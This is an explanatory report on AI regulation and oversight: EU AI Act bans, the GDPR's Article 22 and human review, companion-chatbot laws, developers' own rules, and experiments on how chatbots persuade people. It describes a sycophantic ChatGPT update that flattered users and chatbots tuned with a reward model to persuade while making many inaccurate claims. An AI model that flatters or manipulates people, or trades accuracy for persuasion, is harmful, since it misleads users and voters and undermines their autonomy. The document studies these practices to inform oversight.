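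In May 2026 the European Commission reviewed whether to change the list of bans. It had little experience to draw on, since enforcement had not begun. Nine member states wrote that they saw no need for changes, and just over 10% of the 547 respondents to a public consultation proposed new bans. Companions and mental-health chatbots came up repeatedly. The Commission answered that the most harmful ones could fall under the existing bans, and that it would monitor the rest. Most self-help chatbots do not fit any of the Act's high-risk categories, unless they have a specific function such as recognising emotions. Apart from the bans, the Act mainly requires these products to tell users that they are talking to an AI.

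### Social scoring, emotions and sexual images

Some of the other bans relate more closely to degradation. Article 5(1)(c) prohibits social scoring, in which people are rated over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics and then treated badly because of the score. The ban applies if the treatment occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or if it is unjustified or disproportionate to what the person did.

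The ban on social scoring does not cover a bank that scores a loan applicant on her repayment record. The European Commission treats ordinary credit scoring as high-risk, so the law permits it with added safeguards. If the bank marked her down because of her friendships or private messages, it would be using data from one part of her life against her in another, and the ban might well apply. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court made a similar distinction in its 1969 survey case.

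Article 5(1)(f) bans systems that infer people's emotions at work and in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Employees and pupils are in no position to refuse, and lawmakers also doubted that such systems work reliably. The ban would stop a haulage company from using a camera to rate how cheerful its drivers are, but not from using a device that detects tiredness, because the Act does not count fatigue as an emotion. The ban also does not cover a chatbot that guesses from typed messages that a worker is anxious, because the definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data, such as a face or a voice.

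Outside workplaces and schools, emotion recognition is high-risk but lawful. Several respondents to the consultation wanted it banned in migration as well. The European Commission replied that there was no empirical evidence that high-risk safeguards would fail to protect people. That argument is weak because the safeguards have yet to take effect, so there cannot be much evidence either way. Lawmakers have since postponed them to December 2027 for systems of this kind.

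The newest ban is on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act did not include it. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council and the Parliament each added a version in March 2026. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

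The ban is broader for providers than for deployers. A provider may not offer a system whose purpose is to make such material. It also may not offer a general image generator that foreseeably and reproducibly makes it without major technical modification, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards, such as training the system to refuse or filtering its output. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so a design studio is not liable just because its image software lacks adequate safeguards.

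Unlike the ban on manipulation, this one has no harm threshold. The test is whether somebody used the likeness of the woman in the picture in this way without her freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent. She does not have to show that she lost her job or that anybody took the image for a real photograph. The preamble refers to victims' dignity and personal autonomy, and the rule matches its stated reasons much more closely than Article 5(1)(a) does. Such a rule may have been easier to write because almost nobody defends the practice, whereas advertising and persuasion have many legitimate forms.

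In *Addition to the AI Act* (2026), the campaign group AlgorithmWatch welcomed the planned ban but asked for a precise definition of consent, clear liability and an exemption for depictions of people who do not exist. The European Parliament and Council limited the ban to identifiable people and allowed edits to existing intimate pictures that reveal nothing more, such as changing the background. They also left out cartoonish depictions, so a person humiliated by a crude drawing may have to rely on privacy or criminal law.

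The EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes took effect on 2 December 2026. That day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. Victims can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves. Draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

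### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. Under Article 7, countries that join must have measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy throughout the life of an AI system. The convention's explanatory report adds that AI should not reduce people to data points, and warns against making systems seem human in ways that interfere with dignity. Article 7 goes beyond the AI Act in one respect, since it mentions no minimum level of harm. But it leaves each country to decide what measures to take, so it gives little direct help to a person who feels degraded by a chatbot.

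The convention applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, governments can either apply the convention's obligations or deal with the risks in some other way. A government could therefore join the convention and still do little about the supplement chatbot.

The convention binds a country only once it has ratified it. The European Parliament has approved the EU's accession by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, but the Council of the EU still had to give final approval, according to Sud.ua's Ukrainian report *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. North Macedonia has also signed the convention. Its justice minister said the convention would guarantee that AI respects human dignity, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. The country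 planned to analyse its laws before ratifying.

### Laws on companion chatbots

American states have been more specific about AI companions. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues.

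California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and to publish a protocol for responding to suicidal users. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must by default suggest a break every three hours and take measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation without waiting for a regulator to act.

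Both laws focus on deception about what the user is talking to and on the worst outcomes. Neither generally prohibits a companion chatbot from telling users it missed them or using their affection to keep them subscribed. An earlier draft of the California bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that provision. A reminder every three hours will help users who have forgotten they are talking to a chatbot, but it probably does less for those who know this and confide in it anyway.

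### What developers require of their own systems

Chatbot companies' own rules on persuasion are much more detailed than these laws. The companies revise them often, so the details depend on the version.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude comes close to a definition of rational persuasion. It says Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. Claude must not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The constitution adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. This test resembles the hidden-influence account, but the rule against exploiting biases would also cover pressure that the user can see.

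The constitution also tells Claude to protect users' epistemic autonomy, for example by offering balanced perspectives and encouraging people to think for themselves. One reason is that a system that talks to so many people could shift the views of a whole society by nudging each of them slightly. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does but cannot use it against their customers' interests, so the supplement company could not tell Claude to invent a deadline. Claude should also ignore instructions to demean users in ways they would not want.

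The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that the assistant must not steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. They count psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as forms of steering, and separately tell the assistant not to be sycophantic. The one-sided summary and the flattery would both be suspect under these rules. The rule against steering fits the supplement case imperfectly, because the agenda there is the seller's, not the assistant's own. But OpenAI has also committed not to let its models be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

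The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities rather than rules for how a model talks to people. A model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with harm on a severe scale. The company then has to judge its safeguards adequate before general release. The framework therefore offers more protection against election manipulation than against manipulation of consumers, since a chatbot that flatters people into buying supplements would fall far below the threshold.

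The documents also take effect at different points. Anthropic uses its constitution in training, including to produce and rank example responses. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, but acknowledges that they do not yet do so fully. Rules used in training can shape every conversation, though the model may learn them imperfectly. DeepMind's threshold affects release decisions. It gives the company a definite point at which to stop, but has no effect on a model that stays below it.

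### Training on written principles

It is unclear whether a model can absorb a principle from a document. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tested one way of teaching it. Developers usually add values after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but Minder and colleagues added them from the beginning. They wrote their own constitution and had another model comment on about 10% of the training documents in the first person, citing relevant articles of the constitution. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless, so that the model being trained would not learn to express values only when something was wrong.

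They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Some models saw the comments throughout pretraining, some only near the end and some not at all. All were then trained as assistants in the same way. The models that had seen the comments from the start were best at picking the one answer out of four that complied with the constitution. They also made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one dilemma, an AI finds fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them or hide them so that patients can keep getting the drug.

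On the dilemmas, starting the comments early beat adding them late by about 4 percentage points in the smaller models, which had 1.7 billion parameters, and by 19 points in the larger ones. Adding comments near the end worked as well or better for resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The benefits shrank when the later assistant training did not match the values from pretraining.

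This is decent evidence that written principles can affect choices in situations the principles do not describe, but much weaker evidence about manipulation. The models were tiny by current standards, and Minder and colleagues measured values and risk by which of two options a model gave the higher probability, not by how it behaved towards a person over a long conversation. A model can choose the truthful option in a dilemma about drug trials and still flatter a customer. They also used their own constitution, so the results do not show how well Anthropic's or OpenAI's documents work.

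### Companies as judges of their own limits

The obvious criticism of the developers' rules is that the same company writes the rules, decides whether its product complies and profits from it. The company can also change the rules without anyone's permission. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the document that governs its release decisions, and said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec and its usage policies instead. A few months later, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own framework. Both companies may have had good reasons for these changes.

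A company can also break its own rule without noticing. In the same month, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days, although its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not specifically tested for sycophancy before the release.

Defenders of such rules can reply that the companies know their systems best and can change a document much faster than a parliament can change a law. Publishing the rules also makes it easier to embarrass a company that breaks them. Users who complained about the flattering update, for example, could point to OpenAI's own standard. The rules are often stricter than the law, since Anthropic's restrictions on persuasion apply even when nobody suffers significant harm.

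These replies justify having the rules, but they don't answer the complaint about who judges compliance. The man who bought a supplement because of a false deadline cannot sue under Claude's constitution. Outside rules have begun to take over part of that judging. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. But the code focuses on large-scale risks, and the developers still do most of the assessment themselves.

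## Laws that give people human oversight and review

Most automated decisions about people are lawful. For example, the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act do not cover ordinary credit scoring, so a bank may use software to assess loan applicants. Other laws can still require the bank to involve a person. In the European Union, the main one is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, California has legislated on disciplining and dismissing employees, and the United Kingdom has loosened the version of Article 22 that it inherited from the EU. All of these laws are fairly open about what the human has to do.

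### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically, so the woman whose bank turned her down is covered if the software sent out the refusal by itself. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a general prohibition, which a bank can break even if no applicant objects.

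There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

A bank that relies on a contract or on consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. In practice she can contest a machine's decision but can't require that a human make it in the first place. Under Kaminski and Urban's distinction between procedures and standards, she gets only a procedure. If she explains that she missed payments while in hospital, the reviewer has to consider it, but Article 22 doesn't determine whether illness is a good enough excuse.

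Because of the word "solely", banks could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each refusal. European data protection authorities anticipated this. Their guidelines, quoted in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), warn that a company cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The employee's check has to be more than a token gesture.

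Human review may change little, even when the reviewer is sincere. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, points out that people may follow a computer's recommendation because it seems infallible or because following it reduces their own responsibility. Many of the risks are therefore similar whether software decides or only advises, although Article 22 treats the two situations very differently.

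### When a score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. A lender had rejected an applicant after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

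The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If only the lender's final step counted as the decision, applicants could not have got an explanation from anyone, since the agency would say it had made no decision and the lender would not know how the agency had reached the score.

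The ruling resembles Shany's proposal to treat a recommendation as a decision if people routinely follow it. The Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it, so there will be disputes about lenders who depart from the score in, say, a fifth of cases.

The ruling may also lead the applicant to seek review from the wrong organization. If the agency has added someone else's debt to her file, it can remove the debt and recalculate her score, but it cannot lend her money or decide that a hospital stay excuses a missed payment. Only the bank can do that, and it may reply that a loan officer has already considered her application.

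### What an explanation must contain

To contest a decision, people need to know roughly how it was made. The GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check rated her credit too low.

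The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, so that she could understand which of her data the system had used and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula or a description of every step would not. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

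Knowing which data the bank used would help the loan applicant discover her namesake's debt. It would help her less here to know that an extra €200 a month would have got her the loan because, as Freiesleben and colleagues explain, this does not show that the refusal was wrong.

Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, doubts that complex systems can be explained well enough for human oversight and review. The usual methods only approximate how such a system reached its output, so an explanation may be inaccurate or create unwarranted trust. He would limit fully automated decisions to models simple enough to trace from input to output. He would also not automate decisions that depend on predicting what people will do, such as whether they will default on a loan.

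His objection is weaker against the kind of explanation the Court suggested. Even if the model is very complex, the bank can rerun it with a higher income and report the actual result. But the bank still may not know why the model treats income as it does.

An explanation of one refusal also cannot reveal a pattern across decisions. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that an applicant refused on a bank's website cannot see whether the system turns down a disproportionate share of women. Only someone with access to many decisions, such as a regulator or the bank, can check that.

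### The pending change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would have replaced the article's opening right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. These conditions were close to the existing exceptions, but a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

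At present, an applicant can argue that automation is not necessary for a loan contract because the bank's loan officers could assess her application. Under the Commission's addition, this argument would fail. The Commission said that it did not intend to weaken protections, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Digital rights campaigners disagreed, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* describes the change as weakening a key safeguard.

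National governments, which negotiate through the Council, seem to have sided with the campaigners on this point. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council compromise appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. A summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, lists changes on pseudonymised data, scientific research and data breach reporting, but none to Article 22.

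The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected it to do so in February. Negotiations on the final text can start only after that, although EU leaders had asked for a deal by the end of 2026. The existing Article 22 applies until Parliament and the Council agree. Parliament could still support the Commission's version, but the Council would then have to be persuaded to accept it.

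### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act's oversight rules cover high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, whether they make decisions or only give advice.

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people should be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

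Article 26 applies to the deployer, which in the loan case is the bank. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

This division of labour is sensible, since a bank cannot redesign software it has bought and a developer cannot control how much work the bank gives its staff. But oversight can fail if only one of them does its part, for example if a developer supplies a well-designed override button to a bank whose employees never have time to consider using it.

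Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer for an explanation if she considers that the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This helps people whom Article 22 may not cover, such as a loan applicant turned down by an officer who relied partly on a score. But Article 86 does not entitle the applicant to have anyone reconsider the refusal.

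The European Parliament and Council postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. Article 86 depends on the same list of high-risk systems as the stand-alone rules, so it will probably not help loan applicants much before December 2027.

The same amendments weakened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Companies must help their staff learn about the systems they use, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent, so a bank could not cite the weaker duty to justify using an untrained reviewer.

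### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California's Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, protects employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It would be the first such law in the United States, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, 2026).

CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on a system must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The reviewer can draw on managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

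The law lets the reviewer corroborate an output with the same data that produced it, which makes the check less demanding than the word "corroborate" suggests. AP gives the example of an algorithm that flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, when she had been at the dentist. A reviewer who checks her calendar will find the mistake, but one who checks only the clock records will see that she arrived late and may consider the output corroborated.

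When employers tell employees of the decision, they must disclose in writing that they relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output, and they must name someone to contact. Employees can also ask for a description of their own data that the system used. Earlier versions would have given them a copy of the most recent 12 months of data, which would have made errors easier to find. The law provides for human oversight before the decision but gives employees no right to have it reconsidered afterwards, whereas most of the safeguards in Article 22 of the GDPR apply after the decision.

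The law leaves out gig workers, according to the National Law Review. Late amendments replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed most references to "deactivation", though the enacted text contains no explicit exception for gig workers. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Shaping AI's effect on employment in California* explains that "deactivation" referred to the accounts of app-based workers such as rideshare and delivery drivers. One mention of the word remains in the rules on proof, and lawyers may argue about what it means. But a driver who works as an independent contractor probably cannot rely on the law when an app locks him out, even though losing the account may cost him his income, as being fired would.

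Enforcement is weak even for employees. The Labor Commissioner can choose whether to act, and public prosecutors can also bring cases. The National Law Review notes that employees can sue for penalties on the state's behalf but cannot claim lost wages or compensation for distress. Legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If each dismissal counted as one violation, an employer that unlawfully dismissed a hundred people would owe $50,000, which may be less than the cost of reviewing their cases properly.

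The rules on proof are more favourable to employees. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the law. This matters because an employee can hardly know how much weight a manager gave to a score. Still, an employer with a few other documents on file may be able to argue that the software was only one of several factors.

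Some employers may do more than the law clearly demands. Another article in the National Law Review advises them to train reviewers and to confirm that those reviewers can independently verify each tool's output. Employers that did so would be more likely to find out about the dentist.

### The United Kingdom's looser rules

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules. Most automated decisions with significant effects no longer have to fall under one of the article's three exceptions. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Otherwise, a British bank can automatically refuse applicants without asking for their consent or showing that automation is necessary.

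The applicant keeps most of her rights after the decision. The bank must give her information about it and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The UK has thus largely given up the prohibition but kept the right to contest. The 2025 Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and lets ministers make regulations about what that phrase covers. A government could use this power to expose sham reviews or to set a standard that is easy to meet.

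Parliament's cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded on 14 September 2026 that UK law does not adequately protect people from the risks of AI. According to the summary by Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) in *AI & Human Rights*, the committee wants a dedicated AI law and a regulator that can test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones. It also wants organisations to disclose when AI has assisted a decision and to explain why the system reached its conclusion.

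The 2025 Act requires organisations to tell people about significant decisions that are solely automated. Ludlam and colleagues' statement that people currently need not be told when AI plays a part in a decision is therefore too broad, but it is true for many people whose decision was made by an official or manager advised by software. The committee gives the example of workplace monitoring that leads to unsubstantiated disciplinary action, which an employee can hardly challenge without knowing that AI was involved.

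The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026. Ludlam and colleagues were still advising businesses to look out for the reply in an article published three days after that date.

### What a reviewer needs

Regulators have tried to distinguish real oversight from merely signing off on decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions use personal data, separates meaningful from effective oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Oversight is meaningful if the person is actively involved and in a position to improve decisions. It is effective if that involvement prevents harm or makes decisions fairer and more reliable. A bank can therefore show that its oversight is meaningful partly by describing the reviewer's job, but it needs results to show that the oversight is effective.

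The EDPS also says that a decision can still be automated when a human has the last word. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it wants organisations to presume that the system is acting on its own and to build in safeguards on that basis. This is practical advice rather than an interpretation of the law, but it fits well with the SCHUFA ruling.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in 2026, and the AP's consultation document give more detailed criteria. Neither binds a bank, but the criteria give a good idea of what a bank employee would need in order to check refusals before they go out and hear complaints afterwards.

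**Authority.** The reviewer must be able to approve the loan despite a low score. The EDPS recommends writing the power to override into the job description, and letting reviewers halt the whole system if they suspect a wider fault. The bank could still undermine this authority in practice. AP describes an intermediary who tells the people assessing insurance claims not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. If the bank set its reviewer a similar limit, he would have to leave some wrong refusals in place, even though he could reverse any one of them.

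**Information.** The reviewer needs the applicant's file, an understandable account of why her score is low, some indication of the system's confidence level, and access to facts the software never had. He should be able to phone her, for example, and learn about the hospital stay. The AP warns that if reviewers have no room to consider additional facts, the decision may still count as solely automated. The EDPS advises hiding sensitive data that a reviewer does not need, so a letter confirming the dates of her stay would probably do, without the diagnosis.

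**Time.** If the bank gives him 120 refusals to review in an eight-hour day, he has four minutes for each, with no breaks. He might notice a misplaced comma in her income, but he could not wait for her to find a hospital letter. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight, and recovery periods after difficult decisions.

**Competence.** The reviewer has to understand both lending and the software's typical mistakes. The EDPS recommends training on known failures and automation bias, and periodically testing how people decide without the system. The reviewer also needs confidence in his own judgment. AP gives the example of an interviewer who thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities but starts to doubt himself because an algorithm gave the applicant a 9. A reviewer who believes the woman's explanation may feel just as unsure when the screen shows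 an 82% chance of repayment and the bank requires 90%.

**Freedom from reprisal.** The EDPS observes that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. Lending makes this worse, because the bank will know who approved the loan if the woman defaults, but will never find out that she would have repaid if the reviewer confirms a mistaken refusal. Agreeing with the software is therefore safer for him, even if nobody threatens him. The EDPS recommends looking for the causes of failures instead of scapegoats. For the bank, this would mean judging the reviewer by whether he had good reasons at the time, not by the defaults alone.

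The European Data Protection Supervisor would like more than one person to independently check each case in which a decision has legal or other serious effects. This might catch more errors, but it would roughly double the reviewers' work, and a bank could avoid the extra cost by halving the time they spend on each file.

Even a reviewer who has all of this cannot make up for a bad system. The EDPS says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not be used until its developers have fixed it. AP warns that focusing on the details of human intervention can distract from the possibility that the decision itself is unethical.

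The bank could test whether its reviewer is effective. It could record how often he overrides the software, as the EDPS suggests, though that figure is ambiguous on its own. The EDPS also recommends planting simulated errors where this harms nobody, so the bank could add a few invented files, some listing another person's debt, and count how many of the errors he catches.

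## Experiments on how AI changes people's minds

The AI Act's ban on manipulation depends partly on whether a technique is likely to change an average person's decision, and researchers can test that. In a typical experiment, they ask people how much they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, have a randomly chosen group talk to a chatbot that argues for one side, and then ask everyone again. The persuasive effect is the difference between this group's average final answer and the average in a control group that had no such conversation. An average effect of five points can mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people moved a long way.

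Most of the large experiments are about politics, but one also tested whether a chatbot could steer people towards one of two sleep supplements.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with adults in the United Kingdom. The three samples add up to 76,977, though this total may count some people more than once. Science, which published the paper, issued a correction about the count in February 2026. Participants could collect a fixed fee after two turns of conversation, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

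Opinions moved by about 9 points in the average condition. Conversation itself seems to add to the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues report that a 200-word message written by the model GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by 2.9 points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, so a nine-point shift from one short conversation would have shrunk to between three and four points.

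Hackenburg and colleagues then compared several things that might make a model more persuasive. Larger models were slightly more persuasive, and they estimate that ten times as much computing power in pretraining adds 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, could matter more. OpenAI had post-trained two versions of GPT-4o differently, and their scores were 3.5 points apart even though they were probably the same size.

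They also trained models specifically to persuade. The most effective method used a second model, called a reward model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the average effect of open models, which anyone can download and modify, by 2.3 points. A small open model went from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. The largest relative gain from post-training was 51%. A political group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a big AI company's permission, and the company's rules against manipulation would not apply.

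The models' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight strategies. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values.

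Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average and never more than one. In some conditions the model was given the person's opinion and reasons, and in others it also had nine facts such as age, gender and party. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, an American study by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, which conflicts with the British result. These two studies thus give little support to the fear that an AI system will find each voter's weak spot. But a chatbot may learn much more about someone who confides in it for a year than nine facts from a questionnaire.

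Hackenburg and colleagues think the main mechanism of persuasion is information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effects between conditions. Across the eight strategies, the average correlation between density and persuasion was 0.76, but the margin of error runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the relationship could be anywhere from quite weak to nearly perfect. The researchers did not assign the number of claims directly, so something else that changes with it might explain part of the effect.

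### The cost in accuracy

A model with web search rated the accuracy of the chatbots' claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It counted 81% of the claims as accurate. But several changes that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

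The table shows what happened to persuasion and accuracy when Hackenburg and colleagues changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model added to open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (no clear effect) | +4.9 |
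| Instruction to a large open model to make up facts, compared with an instruction to use them | −0.7 (no clear effect) | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that people do not find false claims more convincing than true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no sign that more inaccurate claims increased persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that a chatbot that needs endless facts will eventually run out of good ones, which would make the errors a by-product of making so many claims.

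Making a persuasive chatbot more accurate would not necessarily make it less persuasive, which is somewhat reassuring. But a developer who trains only for persuasion has no reason to remove the errors. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the best model, instructions, personalisation and post-training would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, roughly 30% of them inaccurate.

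### Voters and candidates

People care more about candidates than about most of a set of 707 policy issues, so they might be harder to persuade in an election. Lin and colleagues tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature in December 2025. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that in late August and early September 2024, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot also tried to persuade its candidate's supporters to vote and the candidate's opponents not to vote.

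Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025), an agency report. Harris supporters moved less towards Trump, with published figures between 1.5 and just over 2 points. Science News gives the larger shift to Harris supporters, but Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* agrees with The Star, as does the release from Rand's university, reprinted in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in Canada and Poland before the 2025 elections. Opposition supporters there moved by about 10 points, and roughly one in ten participants switched their voting intention.

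In their Nature commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) compare these numbers with the effect of political advertising, which realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is loose, since someone can feel four points warmer towards a candidate and still vote against her. In the United States, the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. But about a third of the effect remained a month later, and even a small lasting change could matter in a close race.

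Again, chatbots were most persuasive when they supplied facts and evidence. They made fewer accurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates, across countries and models, even though Lin and colleagues had instructed them to stay factual. Vargiu and Nai suggest that this reflects imbalances in the information encoded in the models. If so, a campaign that uses chatbots could unintentionally spread more falsehoods than its opponent.

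The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as the publisher's release on Nature Asia notes. This makes it hard to call the influence hidden in Susser and colleagues' sense, although the participants could not tell which of the chatbot's claims were false. It also means that telling people a chatbot is trying to persuade them does not stop it from working.

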